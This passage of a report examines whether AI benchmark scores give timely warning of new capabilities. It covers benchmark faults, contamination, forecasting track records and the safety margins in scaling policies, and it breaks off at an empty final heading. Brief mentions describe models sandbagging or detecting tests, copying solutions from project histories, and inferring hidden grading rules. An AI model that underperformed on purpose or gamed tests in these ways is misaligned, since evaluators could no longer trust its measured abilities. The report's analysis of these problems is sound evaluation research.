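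Going from a 2-hour horizon to a 14-hour one takes 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier measured a doubling time of 4.7 months with the smaller limit. At that rate, a tester who kept to that limit would see a 14-hour horizon about 13 months late, which is longer than the 11 months people needed to respond in the earlier example.

To avoid a score that is too low because the model ran out of tokens, testers can raise the token limit until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising at the highest limit tested, it is only a lower bound. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in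 AISI's hacking set would cost about $3,550 per model. But each doubling of the limit added about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. The $3,550 also leaves out the cost of having researchers devise better tools and prompts. Several teams would need to do that work, because any one team may miss something.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested or underperform on purpose, in which case more computing time alone would not correct the score.

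### The delay before public testing

Outsiders usually test a model only after its release, when the developer may already have a better one, such as the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's study. Publishing the results adds further delay. For example, the AISI results of July 2026 covered models released up to April.

If horizons double every 3.6 months and public results appear three months after training ends, the newest model's horizon is about 1.8 times the published one. With a six-month delay, it is 3.2 times. The delay shortens the lead time by the same amount. This matters most for AI that does AI research, because a company can use a model for that work before releasing it.

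Testing unreleased models would remove much of the delay. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Testers who had only the older version would have missed this. But early access depends on the developer's cooperation and may come with limits on what testers can publish, as the redactions in METR's study show.

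A published result can also turn out to be too low when someone finds a better way to run the same model, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Testers can repeat old tests with new methods, but then they have to pay to test old models as well as new ones.

### Faulty items

Benchmarks contain mistakes that can make scores too low or too high. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model writes features that programmers once added to real software projects, and hidden tests check the code. The best models' scores on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken.

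An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents with access to the project's code then inspected each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), while the engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1 percent). The other 445 tasks did not get this review, so the true share could be higher. A separate audit of the whole benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent.

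Some hidden tests make scores too low by rejecting working code that lacks details the instructions never mention. Others check too little and accept incomplete work, which makes scores too high. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model can't reach 80.3 percent without passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could account for some of those passes, and copying could account for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

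Faulty items can also make progress appear to stall. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 software problems, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). A model that solved all the other problems in the set would score about 84 percent, so there was little room left for improvement.

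Some scores on the same benchmark were also too high. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports stricter tests for 251 of the 500 problems. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed, and the top five systems' scores fell by an average of 14.56 points. Nobody could have told from the published scores alone how far the two kinds of error cancelled out.

Errors in FrontierMath mostly made scores too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to Digital Applied (2026), all the models' scores then rose while their rankings stayed similar, which suggests that the old version had rejected correct answers.

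Audits are expensive and miss some faults. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, but its later audit still found these faults. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. AI agents now make audits cheaper, though they found fewer faults in SWE-Bench Pro than the engineers did.

### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

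A model's score is too high if the model has learned the answers in advance. Researchers call it contamination when the test's questions enter the training data. A developer can also tune a model to a test without using the test's questions, by training it on similar questions or on the expected answer format.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the effect of contamination by deliberately contaminating a small Qwen model. A copy fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 percent on six benchmarks. Another, fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the benchmarks themselves, averaged 53.3 percent. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave a higher average than the contaminated copy's, at 61.2 percent.

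Contamination is harder to measure in commercial models because most leading developers do not publish their training data (*Test of Time*, 2025). Researchers instead check whether scores drop when they replace familiar questions with new ones. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with controls. A language model turned each original problem into a template, a rule for choosing new values and a program that computes the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a family of subtraction problems with different names and numbers. The program had to give the original answer when run on the original values.

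Sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each question five times. The main comparison used AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students.

| Problems | Difficulty for the models | How widely they had circulated | Change with fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Hard | Widely | Down from 84.5 to 70.3 percent |
| AIME 2025 | Hard | For less time | Down by half as much |
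| GSM8K | Easy | Most widely | Up 0.35 points |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard | Much less widely | Essentially none |

All 16 models did worse on the fresh AIME 2024 questions. The two controls suggest that rewriting alone does not make problems harder, but AIME may be an exception. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that an exam taken without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and new numbers may not. However, AIME 2025 has the same format. Even if awkward numbers caused the entire drop on AIME 2025, that would leave about 7 of the 14 points lost on AIME 2024 for familiarity to explain.

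Cheng and colleagues spent about $11 per AIME problem to create the programs that generate fresh questions of this kind, and each new question then cost almost nothing. Experts audited 220 of the hard items and accepted them all. The method works only where a program can compute the answer, which excludes much ordinary work.

Contamination distorts a trend if newer models have more of it than older ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that scores can then rise at a different rate from the underlying skill. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an example from November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, mentioned possible hidden grading rules in 14.3 percent of a set of computer tasks, though nothing in its instructions revealed them. Its predecessor did so in 1.6 percent. When asked to harmonise a melody, the newer model could list the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked.

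The same paper reports that small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 83.8 to 68.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. The drops are consistent with tuning to the test, but there was no control like Beyond-AIME to check whether the changed tasks were harder.

The most direct evidence of contamination comes from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. After answering one question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval's programming problems this way, including a spelling mistake in one. Marking every reproduced question as wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 percent and moved it from first to last among four models. That correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some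 of those questions anyway, but it also misses any leaked question that the model did not copy exactly. Two of the other models lost less than 2 points, so contamination on this scale is avoidable.

Keeping tasks private prevents most leaks, but testers have to pay for new tasks and outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Testers can also hold back some tasks from a developer and compare its model's scores on those tasks with its scores on the rest. This comparison matters for FrontierMath because OpenAI funded it and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50 percent of the held-out problems (10) and 18 percent of the others (5). Tuning to the problems OpenAI could see would produce the opposite pattern, so there was no sign of it. But such a large gap suggests that the two groups differed in difficulty or that luck played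 a large part, and either could hide a modest amount of tuning.

### Selective reporting and the wrong measurement

Even if no questions have leaked, a developer can overstate a model's ability by publishing only its best result. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If the developer runs the test five times and reports the best run, the published score will average about 66 percent. Averaging the five runs removes this bias and reduces the random error by more than half, at five times the cost of a single run. Developers can also stop reporting a benchmark on which their models do badly. Fixing the tests, settings and number of runs in advance would prevent both problems. The main drawback for developers is that they could no longer make these choices after seeing the results.

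Even a sound and honestly reported test may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each paper, 29 experts assessed how it defined an ability, chose tasks, scored answers and justified its claims.

Of the papers, 53.4 percent gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. Most defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0 percent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4 percent included a human baseline. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

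The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it does not estimate how far any score is from the truth. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. For advance warning, the most troubling finding is that few benchmarks include human baselines or real tasks. Without these, a rise from 60 to 80 percent may show that models are improving but not how close they are to ordinary adults. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, choosing representative tasks, holding some tasks back and studying the errors. All of this takes expert time, and realistic answers cost more to mark than multiple-choice ones.

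### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

A model that completes a task without cheating can do it under at least one set of conditions, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have needed more computing time, better tools or a test without mistakes. A single success could be luck, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded in at least two separate attempts.

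An invented example shows how unequal the evidence can be. Suppose testers think there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some ability. A model with the ability passes their test 60 percent of the time, while a model without it passes 5 percent of the time through luck or weak marking.

| Result | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| Before testing | 50% |
| One failure | 30% |
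| Three failures with independent methods | 7% |
| One success | 92% |

A single failure leaves a lot of doubt about whether a model lacks a capability. Three failures are much more informative, but only if the attempts used really different methods. If all three had the same inadequate token limit, the second and third may add almost no information.

A success is stronger evidence than a failure only if false passes are rare. If leaked answers let a model without the ability pass 40 percent of the time, one success raises the estimated probability that a model has the ability only from 50 to 60 percent, and one failure lowers it to 40.

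## How much warning past scores gave

Many predictions of AI's abilities from its test scores are now old enough to check. Comparing them with what happened shows how much warning the scores gave and, when it was too little, whether the test or the people interpreting its scores were at fault.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research project AI Impacts, found that machines took about 49 years to get from a human beginner's level to the best human's. A program from 1957 had a rating of around 800, typical of a beginner. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any person had achieved. The average gain was about 43 points a year. At a steady pace, programs would have passed the average player, rated 1,500, in about 1973, some 33 years before they passed the champion.

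The project also measured how long AI took to cross the human performance range in Go, the video game StarCraft and naming objects in photographs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Go programs reached beginner level by 1987 and superhuman level in 2017. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) uses a strong professional, rather than the champion, as the top of the range. For photographs, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares machines with five untrained volunteers and then with a person who had studied the categories.

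| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner to top level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years |
| Go | Up to 19 years | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | More than 14 years | 3 years |

The long times in the last column show how much warning we would get of a champion-level machine. Human-level AI only has to match ordinary adults, so the middle column is more relevant, and it is less reassuring. The first complete chess program apparently already played like a beginner. There is no sign that programs took long to reach beginner level in either chess or StarCraft, though the data on early programs are poor and the StarCraft figure comes from private conversations with people who write such programs.

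A long period of gradual progress can end in a sudden jump. The essay *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* notes that Go programs improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's top player in 2017, made a large leap.

### How often technologies jump above their trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measures a sudden leap by how many years early it came, given the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate but took only 5, so it came 95 years early.

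AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve had a jump of at least a hundred years that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Since AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, these shares are roughly an upper limit for technology in general. Only about 1.4 percent of new data points were large, clear jumps. Chess ratings had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

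These figures can't show how often a jump would make a warning about AI come too late, because AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more. If people need 11 months to respond, as in the earlier example, a one-year jump is enough to leave them no time.

Tracking a different trend could have given warning of some of the largest jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had the range to cross the ocean. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, sixteen years of gains in speed appeared at once in the record for Atlantic crossings. Someone tracking aeroplanes could have foreseen this jump, even though earlier crossings gave no warning of it.

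By contrast, the trend in explosive power gave no warning of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives for their weight rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. In 1945 it jumped to about 4,500 times that of TNT because of a newly discovered physical process, which no record of earlier explosives could have revealed.

### School mathematics

MATH is a test made up of mathematics contest problems that require a worked-out answer instead of a multiple-choice selection. In August 2021 the best AI system solved 6.9 percent of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created the test, offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting the best score in June of each of the next four years. They expected 12.7 percent in 2022 and just over 50 percent in 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, who had expected slower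 progress.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the score in June 2022 was 50.3 percent. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, reached that score three years earlier than forecast. Google released the result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7 percent, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

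More effort would probably not have fixed the forecast. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 score from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. Minerva's result, four years before that date, was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast.

A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested a better reason for caution. Hardly anyone had tried MATH yet, and scores on a new test may be low only because few people have worked on it. The reader gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its publication.

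Forecasters underestimated progress on two of the contest's three other benchmarks. MMLU scores rose to 68 percent, against a forecast of 57.1 percent, and scores on a video test rose somewhat faster than expected. Progress was somewhat slower than expected on the third, which tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

Forecasts for the next year were much better. The best MATH score reached 69.6 percent by June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) placed this at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had published a year before, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Steinhardt had listed the likely sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each might add. Most did contribute, though he forgot that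 larger models would also train on more data. This approach works when next year's gains come from methods people already know.

Some people learned scores before they were published. One participant in these contests declined to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Everyone else therefore had that much less warning.

### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants must write a proof for each problem, which human experts grade. About the top 8 percent of contestants win gold.

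In 2022 a tournament asked 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on general questions, to predict events including an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent and AI experts put it at 8.6 percent. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often disagree about AI, gave similar odds. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano 2022) lists less than 8 percent for Christiano and more than 16 percent for Yudkowsky. AI reached gold level in July 2025.

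AI also did better than forecasters expected on the tournament's questions about MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, so their error was probably not just bad luck on one unlikely event. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

Forecasters had a relevant warning score in this case but made too little of it. Minerva's result came three years before the gold medal and more than three months before the tournament collected its final forecasts, around October 2022. A commenter on Steinhardt's first post was surprised that Metaculus's date for an AI gold medal had hardly moved after the MATH result.

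The olympiad's own points gave clearer notice than its medals:

| Year | Points out of 42 | Achieved by |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 | Google DeepMind |
| 2025 | 35 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| 2026 | 42 | Xiaohongshu and Huawei |

The 2024 score earned silver, but four complete solutions had been enough for gold in three of the ten years up to then. Anyone who looked at the points in July 2024 could have seen that gold was close, 12 months before it came. That is slightly more than the 11 months people needed in the earlier example. The steady rise of seven points a year is partly luck, though, because it compares different kinds of systems. The 2024 system, AlphaProof, worked in a formal proof language and took two to three days, with help from a separate program for geometry. The 2025 scores came from language models.

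Even a careful forecast from the weeks before the 2025 contest failed to anticipate the change of method. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* gave a 70 percent chance that AlphaProof would win gold and a 60 percent chance that some language model would solve three problems. At the time, language models were solving two of six problems on a similar American contest, though an unreleased one from Google solved three. The forecast gave only a 5 percent chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually the hardest. OpenAI's model solved the first five problems, including problem 3.

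The same forecast explains why points alone can mislead. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no contestant solved, by repeatedly applying one property in a tedious analysis of cases. It failed on two problems that could not be solved this way. A person who solved problem 6 would very likely have solved easier problems too, but that inference did not hold for AlphaProof.

Alexander Wei of OpenAI is a former doctoral student of Steinhardt's. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei recalled that in 2021 he predicted AI would score 30 percent on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

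The olympiad can no longer give much warning, because AI models have reached its maximum score of 42. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants in July 2026 had perfect scores. An investor who gave the problems to four other leading models said that all four scored 42. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, puts the previous year's best AI score at 35, so AI went from a new record to the maximum in one year.

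### Years near zero on ARC-AGI

The first ARC-AGI benchmark consists of small visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Its creator, François Chollet, intended it to measure how well a system handles tasks it has never seen. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says scores took four years to rise from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* announced that o3 had scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. At the earlier pace of 1.25 points a year, going from 5 to 75.7 percent would have taken about 57 years. The announcement called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase".

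The jump looks smaller beside the other scores from that year. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* notes that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, had scored up to 32 percent. The researcher Jeremy Berman had reached 53 percent by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a program that generated and improved candidate solutions. OpenAI had released o1-preview that September, so the new approach gave about three months' warning, though not to people who followed only the GPT series.

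As with the aeroplanes, a different trend was the useful one, in this case the progress of reasoning models. Models without reasoning still did badly on the first ARC-AGI test in March 2026. The flat scores from 2020 to 2024 fairly described the old method's progress, but they were a poor guide to how AI as a whole would progress.

o3's score was itself a warning of what came next. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 to 24 percent with the same model, and the best on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55 to 71.7 percent. By autumn 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, every major general-purpose model was using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. They had published an international report on AI safety in January and found that progress was too fast for a yearly report, so they issued an early update. Anyone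 who had treated the December jump as a sign of rapid gains on problems with checkable answers would have been right.

ARC Prize announced a harder second version in March 2025, according to the list of posts on its website. OpenAI's scores on it rose more gradually at first, from about 3 to 18 percent. The third version, from March 2026, repeated the pattern of the first in months instead of years. The first row of this table comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the other results were described above.

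| Time in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.43% and 0.18% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100%, with a special set-up |

About two months passed between the first score clearly above zero and the score of 62.7 percent. An alert level of 5 percent would have seemed very cautious in the spring, but it would still have given people far less than 11 months of warning.

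ARC Prize also reviewed 160 replays from the spring models to try to explain their near-zero scores. Each replay shows the model's moves next to its reasoning. This can reveal that a model understood a game but played it badly, a kind of partial progress that barely raises the score. Reading replays takes much more work than comparing percentages, and judgments about them are harder to turn into an alert level.

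None of these jumps marked the arrival of human-level AI. ARC Prize describes the series as measuring the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and it replaces each version as AI catches up, so a perfect score means that one known gap has closed. Anyone who took a score of 85 percent on the first version as a sign of human-level AI would have raised a false alarm in December 2024.

### From FrontierMath to famous open problems

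FrontierMath problems take experts hours or days, and a program can check the answers. The best score on the main set reached 40.7 percent by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues give lower figures for that year, about 10 percent at the start and 25 percent in the autumn. They probably left out the 24 percent that OpenAI announced for o3 months before releasing the model. On Tier 4, the hardest part, GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 31 percent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026.

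Then AI began to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. On 4 December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shapes of four-dimensional spaces.

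The scores made the direction of progress clear enough. Language models showed they could write olympiad proofs 15 months before the October proofs, and the best FrontierMath score passed 40 percent about ten months before them. But FrontierMath problems have known answers, unlike open problems, and nobody had established which FrontierMath score would correspond to success on open problems. An alert level of 40 percent looks sensible only in hindsight. Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4 little more than a month before the first of the October proofs.

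80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* reports that METR also saw no sign of a change of pace in the mathematics scores. One explanation is saturation, since Astra had little room left to improve on Tier 4.

Steady progress could also produce a burst of proofs. Suppose that the chance of solving a problem in one serious attempt follows the S-shaped curve of the capability index. A system whose ability is four units below the problem's difficulty would succeed about 2 percent of the time. If its ability rose by one unit every two months, its chance of success would reach 50 percent after eight months. Many famous problems of similar difficulty would then be solved within a few months of each other.

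Repeated attempts would make the first success come earlier. At 2 percent per attempt, a hundred independent attempts have about an 87 percent chance of at least one success. Making that many is practical for a developer if a proof checker such as Lean automatically sorts good proofs from bad ones. A test that allows one attempt per problem would show a very low score when a company with enough computing power could already expect a proof.

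The most direct warning came when AI solved easier open problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture by July, about three months before the October results. A record of which open problems AI had solved, how long each had stood and how many attempts it took might have been a better guide than FrontierMath. But companies seldom announce their failures, so outsiders would have had trouble working out the success rate.

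### Software forecasts that lasted a month

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year. The longest software time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Progress had recently looked faster, so Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance of a figure between 15 and 40.

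In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after its predecessor. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the forecasts already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 12-hour figure alone was weak evidence, because the bottom of its wide confidence interval was barely above the old model's horizon. Cotra relied more on the individual tasks. Of the test's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Given very precise instructions, agents had also built web browsers and compilers that would have taken a person weeks or months to build.

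Cotra also doubted that the old trend would apply to longer tasks. A person debugging one failing test can't usefully share the work, but a team can divide up a month-long project. If AI agents can do the same, a system that handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on much larger projects, and the horizon could start to grow faster than exponentially. Cotra expected this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

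METR's November results make the January forecast look much better than it did in February. Public models reached up to 27 hours, close to the original median of 24 and well within the original range. The comparison is imperfect because METR used new and harder tasks, while Cotra's guess of more than 100 hours was for tasks like the old ones. Models might have reached 100 hours on the old set, but it had too few long tasks to measure that. Because models had nearly exhausted the old test, one surprising score was enough to overturn the forecast, and we can't tell from later scores whether that was justified.

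The revision also affected a more serious forecast. In January Cotra had given a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, which some other forecasters thought was too high. After February the estimate again seemed about right. Cotra wrote that, for the first time, no solid trend showed that full automation would not happen soon.

### A year in which the trend held

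Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results. The forecasts came from 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025, most of whom had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
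| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The first two forecasts, made a year ahead, were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast was easier than the table suggests, because o3's score of 24 percent became known while the survey was being prepared and updated. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

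The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may have come from faulty problems in the test. Epoch AI doubted that such problems had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit found enough of them to put the highest practical score at around 84 percent. If that limit is right, a forecast of 88 percent was very unlikely to come true, however capable the models were.

The error was largest on Cybench. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend at all and argued that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to hold back high scores to avoid scrutiny. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had extended the trend.

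The same people predicted the real-world effects of AI progress less accurately than they predicted the scores. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2 percent when the result was about 0.6 percent.

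Skill at predicting scores also gave no indication of whose long-term views were right. Forecasters who expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions likewise showed no relationship to their views about long-term risks.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

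The table compares the cases. Lead time is the time from the clearest earlier score to the event, so in some cases people had more warning than they used.

| Event | Lead time | Error of the forecasts | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent on MATH, June 2022 | None: no public score between 7 and 50 percent | Three years too late | New training method |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 12 months from the silver-level score | Odds of 2 to 16 percent in 2021–22 | Cautious forecasters |
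| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | About 3 months from o1-preview | Old trend decades too slow | New training method |
| 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | About 2 months from 7.8 percent | Spring scores suggested a long wait | New models, partly better set-ups |
| Famous open problems, from October 2026 | About 10 months from 40 percent on FrontierMath | No score tied to the event | Unknown event score, then an exhausted test |
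| Software horizon, end of 2026 | Not settled | Seemed too low in February, about right in November | Nearly exhausted test |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 12 months | 0.7 points too low | The trend held |

The causes call for different remedies. Better forecasters would have helped most with the olympiad, where the evidence was public, and a larger supply of hard tasks would have helped with software. New training methods are harder to deal with, because the first score from a new method may already be high. Testing each new kind of system early and tracking it separately helps, as o1-preview shows, but Minerva had no public predecessor with a middling score.

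Most of these cases were included because they surprised people, so they can't show how often forecasts fail. Benchmarks chosen before the results were known are a fairer sample, and Steinhardt's first contest and the 2025 survey provide nine. AI did better than forecast on seven, though only barely on two of those, and worse on the other two. The two largest misses, 38 points on MATH and 20 on Cybench, were both underestimates. Nine is a small sample, and organisers tend to choose tests with plenty of room for improvement, but the pattern suggests that forecasters lean towards underestimating AI.

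Forecasters do not underestimate technological progress in general. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and its experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, unlike MATH scores in 2022.

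Trends can also raise false alarms. Grace describes one from the nineteenth century, when the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships was growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Around that time, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, a civilian ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

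## Turning a reading into a decision

Because forecasts can be wrong in either direction, several leading AI companies have tried to decide in advance what they will do when a model reaches a given score. They name an ability they consider dangerous, set an alert level below it to leave a safety margin, and test often enough to catch a model between the two.

### How wide the margin has to be

A model can fall just short of the alert level on one test and keep improving until the next. The margin has to cover that interval as well as the time the company needs to respond:

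safety margin ≥ points gained per month × (months between tests + months to respond)

Suppose a model has the feared ability once it scores 80 on a test, the best model gains 4 points a month, the company tests every three months, and safeguards take two months to install. The margin between the alert level and 80 must be at least 4 × (3 + 2) = 20 points, so the alert level can be no higher than 60. In the worst case, the best model scores 59 and the company carries on. Three months later the best model scores 71 and the company starts work on the safeguards. They are ready two months after that, when the best model reaches 79.

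If the pace doubles to 8 points a month, the model that scored 59 will be at 83 by the next test, past the feared ability. The company could lower the alert level to 40. If it keeps the 20-point margin, the model will cross that margin in two and a half months. The safeguards take two of those months, so the company has to test every two weeks. Doubling the pace cuts the longest gap it can allow between tests to a sixth. Above 10 points a month, the safeguards take longer than the margin allows, and no testing schedule is fast enough.

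Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for more efficient methods). It also called for tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The policy left a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute between the alert and the capability it warned of. If a model narrowly avoided the alert, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test, with a further factor of 1.5 left in the margin.

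If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the fourfold rule would require a test about every seven months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 would leave the company about two months to respond. If it grew a hundredfold a year, tests would come twice as often, but the company would have only one month to respond. Scheduling tests by compute keeps them frequent enough when growth speeds up, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to install safeguards.

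### What became of Anthropic's warning signs

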